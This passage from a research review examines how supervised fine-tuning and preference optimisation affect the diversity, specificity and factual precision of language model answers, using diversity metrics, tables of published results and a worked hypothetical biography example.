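The score also depends on which prompts researchers use to estimate $p(y)$. A simple estimate is the reply's average probability over a batch of $P$ prompts. If the batch includes the reply's own prompt, this average is at least $p(y \mid x)/P$, so the score cannot exceed $\log P$. The maximum score with 64 prompts is about 4.2, and a ratio of 500 requires at least 500 prompts.

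A matching test uses the same idea and is easier to interpret. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) observes that "I don't know" could answer almost any question, which makes the original question hard to guess. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured this by calculating how likely each text was under every prompt in a batch, then counting how often the text's own prompt gave the highest probability. With 64 prompts, text that didn't depend on its prompt would match 1.6% of the time.

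They applied the test to the reasoning that AI agents write before acting, not to chat answers. One of their measures of how much the reasoning depended on the prompt correlated at 0.39 with final task performance. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, had a slightly negative correlation with performance.

Researchers could adapt the test to biographies by blanking out names and dates and asking a judge which of ten people each answer described. A judge who guessed would be right 10% of the time. A mention of the footbridge would identify Oelrich, whereas "Building and teaching both had a place in her life" might fit several of the ten. The people would need to have similar careers, because even a vague answer such as "Plants interested him" would be easy to match with a botanist if the other nine were engineers.

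Neither the matching test nor the mutual-information score would detect that answers share a template. "Marta Oelrich was an engineer best known for a footbridge in Cēsis" follows the same pattern as the biography of Jonas Terrell, but its facts still identify her. Across-prompt diversity can reveal shared patterns because it compares the answers with one another, though it also rises when the subjects differ.

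Across-prompt diversity has another weakness, which follows from an identity that Wang and colleagues use:

$$H(Y) = I(X; Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The total variety of a model's answers, $H(Y)$, is the sum of the part that depends on the prompt and the part that varies when someone repeats a prompt, so two models can differ greatly in both parts and still have the same total.

| Model's behaviour with 16 prompts | Total variety | Depends on the prompt | Varies within a prompt |
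|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of 16 stock answers at random | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Gives each prompt its own fixed answer | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

The matching test can distinguish these models, but across-prompt diversity computed from one answer per prompt cannot, because it reflects total diversity. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour in the top row "template collapse".

### Repeated samples for one prompt

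Distinct-n measures variety of wording. It divides the number of different n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) in a set of answers by the total number of words. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) points out that replies can be diverse but uninformative, as with "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you". These three replies contain 11 words, 9 of them different, so their distinct-1 is 0.82. "She was born in Riga", "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Rome" make three incompatible claims but score only 0.47.

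Embedding distance, the main measure in the Olmo 3 comparison, recognises paraphrases better, but it can miss a small change that alters a fact, such as 1884 becoming 1886.

Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier to label whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score rises when more pairs of answers contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues found that making the Olmo 3 Think model skip its reasoning raised the score on school mathematics from 0.70 to 0.87 but did not change embedding diversity. They attribute the increase to a greater variety of wrong answers, so higher entailment-based diversity on factual questions may indicate more errors.

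For very short answers, researchers can simply count exact matches, as *The One-Word Census* (2026) did with 105 models.

### How well the scores match human judgement

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested whether diversity measures respond to content or only to wording. Crowd workers wrote five replies with different content to each prompt, then rephrased one of their own replies five times. A valid measure of content diversity should score the first set higher. A separate test varied a model's temperature and checked whether the scores changed with it. The table gives the range of correlations over three writing tasks.

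| Measure | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.76–0.91 | 0.33–0.57 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65–0.80 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69–0.81 | 0.63–0.85 |

Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its meaning. This makes temperature a weak standard for validating a measure of diversity. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) used temperature as one of its standards, though its measure also correlated strongly with human judgement. Human ratings have limits too, because raters tended to give low diversity scores to poorly written sets of replies unless told to ignore quality, and they struggled with sets of more than ten.

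Zhang and colleagues compared 12 measures against GPT-4o's ratings. On their main dataset, embedding-based measures matched those ratings on 72% to 81% of pairs, while n-gram measures matched them on 48% to 74%. The two groups did about equally well on one of two other datasets. GPT-4o's ratings don't always match people's, which limits what can be concluded from these rankings.

Their tests with altered sentences do not depend on GPT-4o. They took sets of four sentences and replaced two so that three of the four expressed the same idea. The average distinct-4 score fell only from 93.0 to 89.9, while an embedding measure based on each sentence's nearest neighbour fell from 20.1 to 9.5. When they shuffled the words of the original sentences into nonsense, both scores rose above their starting values. Embeddings therefore handle paraphrases better, but neither measure penalises gibberish. *Sampling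 More, Getting Less* (2026) accordingly counts diversity as meaningful only when it adds valid, useful outputs.

Diversity scores are also poor evidence about vagueness. Gero, Petridis and colleagues (2021), in *Lightweight Decoding Strategies for Increasing Specificity*, had GPT-2 complete phrases such as "Cryptography is used by". Two experts rated how specific the completions were on a scale from 0 to 4.

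| How the model chose words | Human-rated specificity | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| Higher temperature | 1.51 | 0.67 |
| Extra weight on rare words | 2.27 | 0.70 |
| Extra weight on words associated with the topic | 2.27 | 0.52 |

A higher temperature made the wording more varied without making it more specific. A method based on mutual information, which favours topic words, made answers more specific but less varied. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch between variety and specificity. Judges told to prefer specific replies chose their mutual-information system over an older translation-based system, even though the older system's distinct-1 score was almost twice as high.

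### Effects of temperature, length and prompts

Sampling settings and prompts can change every one of these scores even when the models are equally generic. The table summarises the likely effects.

| Measure | Higher temperature | Longer answers | Choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity ratings | Little change in Gero and colleagues' test | More chances to include a specific detail | Small talk invites stock replies |
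| Word rarity | Rises, especially if the text becomes nonsense | Depends on the share of common words | Technical subjects raise it |
| Counts of details | May add names and dates, including wrong ones | Rise | Well-documented subjects raise them |
| Mutual information and matching | Fall if irrelevant words replace relevant ones | Usually rise, because there are more clues | Similar prompts lower them |
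| Across-prompt diversity | Rises | Depends on the underlying score | Unrelated subjects raise it |
| Distinct n-grams | Rise strongly | Fall, because common words recur | Open-ended prompts raise them |
| Embedding distance | Rises | May miss differences late in a long answer | Open-ended prompts raise it |
| Entailment-based diversity | Rises if answers contradict each other more | Harder for the classifier to judge | Contested questions raise it |

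The effect of temperature on specificity is less settled than the table suggests. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that low temperatures favoured common, safe words, while high temperatures favoured rarer words, such as relevant names, but increased the risk of error. Unlike Gero and colleagues, they did not measure the effect with specificity ratings.

Karouzos and colleagues used a version of distinct-n that corrects for length by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws of the same size. Dividing mutual information by the number of tokens stops long answers from scoring higher merely for being long, but it also reduces how much one specific fact can raise the score of a long, mostly generic answer.

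A prompt's wording matters as well as its subject. Huang and colleagues made GPT-2's answers more specific without any training by including examples with specific answers in the prompt. Any examples and system instructions must therefore also match in a paired comparison. Sampling settings are harder to match with commercial models because, as *The One-Word Census* notes, providers do not reliably apply the settings users request. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open checkpoints themselves.

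### Choosing measures for a paired comparison

One answer per prompt from each model is enough to compare vagueness. Judges can read the two answers side by side and choose the more specific one, with the order randomised and the lengths matched where possible. With 1,000 messages and five judges for each pair of replies, Li and colleagues detected a modest advantage of 0.11 over their baseline (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). Counting the supported claims in each answer can then show whether the answer judges chose also contains more correct information.

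The mutual-information score and the matching test also need only one answer per prompt, but they require a batch of related prompts. A single outside model should score both sets of answers, because if each model scored its own, the results could reflect how sharply it concentrates its probabilities as well as what it wrote. Across-prompt diversity gives only one number for the whole set of prompts, so the set needs to be large. Repeatedly resampling the prompts would show how much that number depends on a few of them.

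Measuring within-prompt diversity requires more than one sample per prompt, and the number needed depends on the measure. The expected average distance between pairs of answers is the same with two samples as with 16, so researchers can estimate a model's overall average from two samples on each of many prompts. Distinct-n and the Vendi score change with the number of samples, so models being compared need the same number. Finding rare answers takes more samples. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 10% chance of appearing in two samples and a 56% chance of appearing in 16.

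## Which training stage makes answers generic

Most research on generic answers measures how similar a model's answers are to each other. Some experiments find that preference optimisation with PPO or DPO removes most of the variety from repeated answers to one prompt, while others find that SFT has already removed it. There is weaker evidence that either stage makes answers to different prompts more alike, and almost nobody has measured vagueness before and after preference optimisation.

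### Repeated summaries of one post

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and PPO mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 120,000 posts with summaries and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons. PPO then started from the SFT checkpoint. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which helps separate the effect of the reward from that of PPO.

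When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries, PPO did better than SFT, and best-of-16 did better still. But when each model summarised the same post 16 times, the PPO model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, although entailment-based diversity hardly differed.

Kirk and colleagues trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models, on the same task and published exact scores. The table shows the scores for embedding diversity.

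| Model size | Same post: SFT | Same post: PPO | Different posts: SFT | Different posts: PPO | Different posts: best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

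For the largest model, the within-prompt score for distinct n-grams fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06, so this model wrote almost the same summary every time it was given the same prompt.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients ($\beta$) from 0.01 to 1 on LLaMA and found that higher penalties reduced within-prompt diversity and generally made the summaries worse. The exact solution to the RLHF objective cannot explain the drop in diversity, since it predicts more diversity as $\beta$ rises. Something in how PPO reached its final weights probably contributed to the drop, but the experiment did not identify it.

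The result also may not carry over to chat. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences between instruction-following models in initial diversity tests. They suspected that their measures worked best on short outputs and that the RLHF model's longer answers distorted the comparison. The SFT model may also have lacked variety already, because its example answers all came from one model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO.

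### Summaries of different posts

Across-prompt diversity most directly tests whether PPO makes a model answer different questions in similar ways. In the LLaMA experiment, the PPO model scored lower than the SFT model, by a few hundredths at most. Kirk and colleagues consider this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across prompts. Best-of-16 sampling scored about as high as SFT or higher on diversity of wording and meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain the drop.

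The OPT results support this claim less well. Kirk and colleagues describe the PPO models as consistently less diverse in meaning across posts, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 in the smallest model to zero in the largest. The largest PPO model also matched its SFT checkpoint on the other two measures.

The two kinds of diversity can be combined to show how much the answers depend on the prompt. Let $W$ be the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, $A$ the average distance between answers to different prompts, and $u_x$ the average embedding of a model's answers to prompt $x$. If every embedding has length one, the average cosine is $\|u_x\|^2$ within a prompt and $u_x \cdot u_{x'}$ between two prompts, which gives

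$$A - W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|u_x - u_{x'}\|^2$$

The right-hand side measures how far apart the typical answers to two prompts are. For the largest OPT model, it rises from 0.28 after SFT (0.73 − 0.45) to 0.67 after PPO (0.73 − 0.06). After PPO, the model wrote nearly the same summary each time it saw a given post, but different summaries for different posts. The summaries could still share a template, because summaries of posts about a divorce and a broken laptop would have distant embeddings even if they opened the same way.

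*SuperHF* (2023) provides a clearer case of answers converging across prompts. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues had a model write many answers, trained it with a supervised loss on those that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. They measured how much the wording of answers to the same set of prompts overlapped. Without a KL penalty, the answers became very similar while the reward reached its highest level. With a substantial penalty, similarity stayed almost the same as in the pretrained LLaMA, and the reward was only slightly lower.

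Some of the models in this project added irrelevant platitudes to every answer, which made the answers alike across prompts and partly empty. Mukobi and colleagues give these answers only as examples and did not count them. Their main result fits the earlier example of repeated filtering, in which a supervised model's answers become less varied without reinforcement learning. It is unclear why the KL penalty helped here but not in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. The two penalties measure divergence in opposite directions, and the tasks and training methods also differ.

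Rewards for checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train a pretrained Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics. Its wording became less varied, both across answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. Stock openings such as "To solve this problem" became more common, though repeated algebraic steps increased faster. The experiment used neither SFT nor human preferences, so it does not show what effect either would have had.

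### Stories and reasoning after supervised training

In creative writing, SFT often accounts for more of the change. Karouzos and colleagues found this for stories in both Olmo 3 lines. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) suggests the same for two other model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using a different measure. The researchers had every public checkpoint in both families write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured how predictable each story was to another language model by its average surprise per token, which is the SFT loss under that model divided by the number of tokens. In one comparison, they used the pretrained model of the other family, which had no part in writing the story. In the other, they subtracted the surprise under the family's own pretrained model from the surprise under its fully trained model, so a negative result means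 the story is more predictable to the fully trained model.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2: outside reader | OLMo-2: own trained model | Zephyr: outside reader | Zephyr: own trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.915 | +0.434 | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

Stories became more predictable to the outside model after SFT, then slightly less predictable after DPO. To the family's own model, the DPO stories were even more predictable than the SFT stories. DPO therefore seems to have moved the stories towards a style particular to each family, without making them more predictable in general. Part of the rise under the family's own model comes from the scoring method, because a model predicts its own samples well and Zephyr's DPO model scored its own stories. The OLMo-2 SFT and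 DPO stories avoid this problem because neither of the models that scored them had generated them.

Predictability differs from all three kinds of genericness. A predictable story can be full of definite details, and 20 predictable stories can have 20 different plots. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at structure instead, classifying how stories open and how their emotional tone develops. Both became less varied, even in models whose training was meant to protect diversity. Developers who check only wording or embeddings could therefore miss that a model starts most of its stories the same way.

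The choice of measure can change which stage appears responsible. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and they report that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Suppose one model picks at random from 16 fixed biographies of 50 words each. It averages only 0.06 nats of entropy per word, but its biographies may have nothing in common. A second model that chooses evenly between two synonyms at every word has 0.69 nats per word, although all its biographies mean the same thing.

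Models also lose diversity early in training on reasoning tasks. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* compares Pass@1, the chance that one attempt is right, with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. During SFT, Pass@1 improved while Pass@k fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore Pass@k. Suppose a model solves every problem 30% of the time, so its Pass@1 is 30% and its Pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the other half, Pass@1 rises to 50% and Pass@16 falls to 50%.

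Other evidence points to DPO as the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, repeated answers after alignment all had the same meaning. On factual questions like these, repetition is harmful mainly when the answer is wrong.

### How a taste for familiar text could cause vagueness

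Preference data could make answers more conventional even when judges check the facts carefully. *Verbalized Sampling* (Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the suspected cause typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's finding that annotators tended to favour answers to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability, even among answers matched on correctness. A reward model that predicts these annotators' choices perfectly will reproduce the bias, so more preference data would not remove it.

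Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained model. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If SFT has left the probabilities unchanged and all the answers are equally good, RLHF raises each answer's probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results. For example, if two accurate biographies of Oelrich have probabilities of 70% and 30% and $\alpha$ is 0.1, judges would prefer the likelier one in only 52% of comparisons. RLHF would still raise its probability from 70% to 84% at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and to 99% at a $\beta$ of 0.02.

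The same formula shows how a preference for familiar text could produce vague answers. Suppose the model gives each of 20 possible birth years for Oelrich a probability of 4.5% and writes "in the late nineteenth century" the other 10% of the time. The vague phrase is the most likely single answer, although the model names a year 90% of the time. If judges consider all these answers equally good apart from familiarity, the vague phrase's share rises to 20% at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and to 86% at 0.02. When the model gives one year most of the probability, the same bias favors that year instead. Typicality bias should therefore cause the most vagueness about facts the model has learned least well.

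Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, and Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories offer the theory little support. The stories became slightly less predictable to an outside pretrained model after DPO, whereas a strong typicality bias in the DPO data should have made them more predictable. Ten story prompts are too few to rule out the bias, and the outside model was not the one from which training started, but the result suggests that other features of the preferred answers can outweigh familiarity.

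### Less variety but more useful answers

A fall in diversity may matter little to users if most of the lost answers were poor. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), by Shypula and colleagues, found more diversity among the high-quality outputs of preference-tuned models. Such models can still be less diverse overall. Suppose an SFT model writes 16 different stories, four of them good, while a preference-tuned model writes 16 stories that resemble each other more, but 14 are good and these have six different plots. A reader then has six good plots to choose from with the preference-tuned model and four with the SFT model.

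The conclusion depends on who judges which outputs are good. If a judge shares the reward model's preferences, unconventional stories may fail the quality test, and their disappearance will then not count as a loss of variety. The result also concerns variety among samples, so it does not show whether any single good answer is specific.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that an aligned model gathers into one response what a base model spreads over many. Asked what Oelrich is known for, a base model might mention the footbridge in one sample and her teaching in another, while the aligned model mentions both every time. In this case, within-prompt diversity falls, but each answer is less vague and tells the user more.

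This argument mainly concerns the gap between base and aligned models, so it does not show whether SFT or preference optimisation combines claims from many possible answers into one. Researchers could check by sampling the SFT checkpoint 16 times, listing the distinct supported claims across those answers, and counting how many appear in a single answer from the preference-optimised model. Longer answers have room for more claims, so the comparison should limit answer length.

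### Supervised training on varied answers

SFT does not have to narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues tested whether it can bring a model's variety closer to that of the people who wrote the training answers. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

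A ratio $R$ above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four answers to a survey question, giving a collision probability of 0.30. A model that chooses the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10% has a collision probability of 0.82 and an $R$ of 2.7. A model that chooses evenly among all four has an $R$ of 0.83.

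Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on answers from three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four moved close to 1. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of whole programs. The models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1, and SFT moved them towards it.

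They also proved a limit on how far the model's variety can differ from the target's:

$$|C(\text{people}) - C(\text{model})| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

If SFT reduces the divergence to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT trains the model to reduce this divergence, so more examples from the target population should eventually bring the variety of the model's answers close to the population's. Preference optimisation trains the model towards a different distribution, which may itself be narrow.

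The result suggests that when SFT makes a chat model's answers less varied, the example answers are part of the cause. Thousands of people answer the same survey question, but a chat dataset often has only one answer per prompt, and one AI model may have written most of them. In that case, the bound would guarantee only that the tuned model's answers become about as varied as those of the model that wrote the examples. The experiments also don't measure vagueness, since a model that accurately copies people's answers will copy the vague ones too.

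### Default answers and answers on request

A model that always gives the same kind of answer may still be able to give others when a user asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two reasonable actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of a model to favour each side of six such pairs of values, then asked the copies new questions with and without an instruction to favour one side.

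The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. With all three methods, the models increasingly favored the trained side when the prompt gave no direction. With SFT, they chose it on nearly every new question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference also appeared in free-form answers and on topics absent from training.

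Further training also made the models worse at taking the other side on request. With DPO and RLHF, this loss was greater when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker. Dierking and colleagues then asked the models to identify which action matched a given value. On most questions where the models had failed to take the other side, they also failed to identify the matching action, so refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures. Fine-tuning on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default.

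The experiment shows that one-sided training data can narrow a model's answers under any of the three methods. It does not show how much narrowing DPO or RLHF would add after an ordinary SFT stage, because each method started from the original model and the standard training labels all favoured one side. A model that always recommends independence gives similar answers across prompts, but each answer can still be very specific about how to achieve it.

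### A direct test of vagueness

None of these experiments measured whether answers became vaguer between SFT and preference optimisation. The closest evidence, from studies of factual accuracy, does not support a general increase in vagueness. Ouyang and colleagues' SFT model gave uninformative answers to TruthfulQA more often than their model after PPO, and Lin and colleagues' DPO model added details to its answers. Kang and colleagues' models became less specific on unfamiliar subjects, but their reward deliberately penalised false claims.

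A direct test would compare an SFT checkpoint with three models trained from it. The first would go through ordinary DPO, the second through more SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs, and the third through DPO with extra pairs that penalise vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that a similar treatment for reward models, adding pairs whose rejected answer shows a known bias, reduced their average miscalibration by 6.9%. To make pairs that penalise vagueness, researchers could replace the names and dates in a good answer with general phrases and mark the rewritten version as rejected.

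The prompts should include requests for biographies, explanations and advice. For the biographies, researchers would first repeatedly ask the SFT checkpoint short questions about each person to find out which facts it reliably gets right. An answer that leaves out a birth year is needlessly vague if the model can reliably give the correct one. Otherwise, the omission may be sensible.

Each model would write answers of about 150 words, first with no further instruction and then with a request to be as specific as possible. Judges who do not know which model wrote which answer would choose the more specific answer in each pair, and a fact-checker would count the supported claims that give a particular name, date, place or number. With 1,000 pairs on different prompts, the share of pairs in which judges choose the SFT answer would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a 55%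 share would be hard to attribute to chance.

If the DPO model gave vaguer answers about facts it knew, but was as specific as the SFT model when asked to be, DPO would have changed its default behavior but not its ability to give specific answers. If further SFT on the preferred answers made the model just as vague, that would suggest the preferred answers were the cause. If only DPO made answers vaguer, and adding the extra pairs removed the effect, the contrast between preferred and rejected answers would be responsible.

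## Whether accuracy is gained by saying less

A model can raise the share of its claims that are true by drawing more fully on what it knows. It can also do so by dropping doubtful claims or making them vaguer, but this doesn't give the reader more correct information. Some reports of experiments that reward accuracy include enough detail to tell the two apart, and the results differ.

### One birth date at three levels of precision

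Suppose a model has read very little about Marta Oelrich, and a user asks when she was born. The model could name a day, a decade or a century. Anyone born on 12 March 1884 was also born in the 1880s and in the nineteenth century, so a vaguer answer is always at least as likely to be true. It also tells the reader less. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim $c$ about a person as

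$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log N_c}{\log N}$$

where $N$ is the number of people in a database and $N_c$ is the number who fit the claim. In Wikidata, 20,313 of about 12.4 million people were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28.

The next table applies this formula to an invented database of 10 million people, of whom 100 were born on the same day as Oelrich, 300,000 in the same decade and 2.5 million in the same century. The chances of being right are also invented.

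| Answer | Chance that it is true | Information | Chance times information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On 12 March 1884" | 15% | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| "In the 1880s" | 70% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| "In the nineteenth century" | 98% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

A tool that counts claims treats each answer as one claim, so a model could raise its precision from 15% to 98% by giving the century instead of the day, without learning anything. By the measure in the last column, the decade is the best choice because it gives the reader the most correct information on average. If the harm from a false answer exceeds about 0.24 on the same scale, the century becomes the best choice.

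In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed a way to set how precise a model's claims are based on its uncertainty. They sampled 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and grouped answers with the same meaning. Starting from the most common group, they added the groups closest to it in meaning and had GPT-4o write a claim that covered them all. For example, if the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, 2019 is added before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.

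They used half the questions to find how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy. On the other half, accuracy stayed within the range the method guarantees. Claims that covered more samples were true more often. The same happened on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches on which the model was already more accurate.

This method adds no knowledge, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from saying less, and some of its claims contain almost no information. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", it kept only the year at one setting, and at a stricter one it wrote that his birthday was not a typical or common date. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every setting shown, which suggests that it had learned to remove more detail from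 some claims than from others.

Making a doubtful claim vaguer can work better than deleting it. Goren and colleagues had five models rate their confidence in each claim of a long answer and write several vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. Their method then kept the most specific version that passed a confidence threshold. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, this lowered the average error rate across different amounts of retained information by 21% on biographies and 13% on a broader set of questions.

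*Factuality on Demand* (2026) builds the deletion approach into training, using examples that drop the fewest low-confidence details needed to reach a requested level of accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs contained only verified facts, while the comparison methods produced no such outputs.

### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

Some rewards for accuracy favour short answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes giving an answer 1 point if evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a biography with ten claims earns the point 35% of the time, and one with three claims earns it 73% of the time. The design relies on the KL penalty to preserve correct answers the starting model would have given.

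Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead put detail into the reward. For an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported by web searches, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and $J$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The reward includes the judge because a model can be accurate and detailed about the wrong subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

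Which answer scores higher depends on the weights. The earlier comparison of metrics used two biographies of Oelrich, a shorter one with 8 true claims out of 10 and a longer one with 15 out of 20. Without the judge, the shorter one scores 0.749 and the longer one 0.742 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, but 0.947 and 0.992 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. At the $\mu$ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, the judge's verdict would outweigh either difference.

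They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, and used SFT to teach it to reason before answering. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the most accurate one became the SFT example. From that checkpoint, they ran either DPO, on pairs of answers that differed in precision but not much in length, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, with win rates judged by GPT-4o.

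| Model | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT + DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT + GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT made answers more accurate partly by making them less detailed, since the number of true claims fell by a quarter. In the second stage, DPO and GRPO each raised precision by another 12 points and more than restored the lost detail. By these measures, they did more than make the model cautious. But the low win rate after DPO suggests that more true claims do not always make a better answer.

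Chen and colleagues then tested the parts of the reward separately, using GRPO each time.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
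| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most precise model also scored lowest with the judge. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and reduced the number of true claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 11 points.

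Rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers here, although the researchers had warned that it could. This may be because their formula divides by $T+1$. A perfect answer scores 0.5 with one claim and 0.9 with nine, so even the "precision" term partly rewards detail.

The researchers considered human fact-checking too expensive, so no one checked these results by hand. The training reward and the final scores also came from versions of VeriScore, although these used different underlying models.

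Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that a reward based on FActScore made answers less complete. Their SFT model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its R1 model. They trained it using GRPO, with three different rewards for factual accuracy. The precision and recall figures below come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rates come from LongFact, another set of long-answer prompts.

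| Training | Precision | Recall at 32 claims | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.2% | 50.3% | – |
| FActScore reward | 64.7% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 56.8% | 61.6% | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 59.7% | 66.3% | 79.3% |

The last reward uses a checklist of facts for each question. Li and colleagues built it by sampling eight answers from the pretrained model and keeping the claims that Wikipedia supported. The reward is higher when the policy's answer covers those facts without contradicting them, and a separate model scores how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. Every fact on the checklist came from the pretrained model's own answers, so training could increase recall without teaching the model anything new.

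This is some of the best evidence that training can help a model use more of its knowledge. Without the checklist, the method had the opposite effect. Training the pretrained model with the truthfulness score as its only factual reward raised precision on LongWiki from 43.5% to 72.4% but lowered recall from 66.1% to 36.9%.

### Rewards for declining to answer

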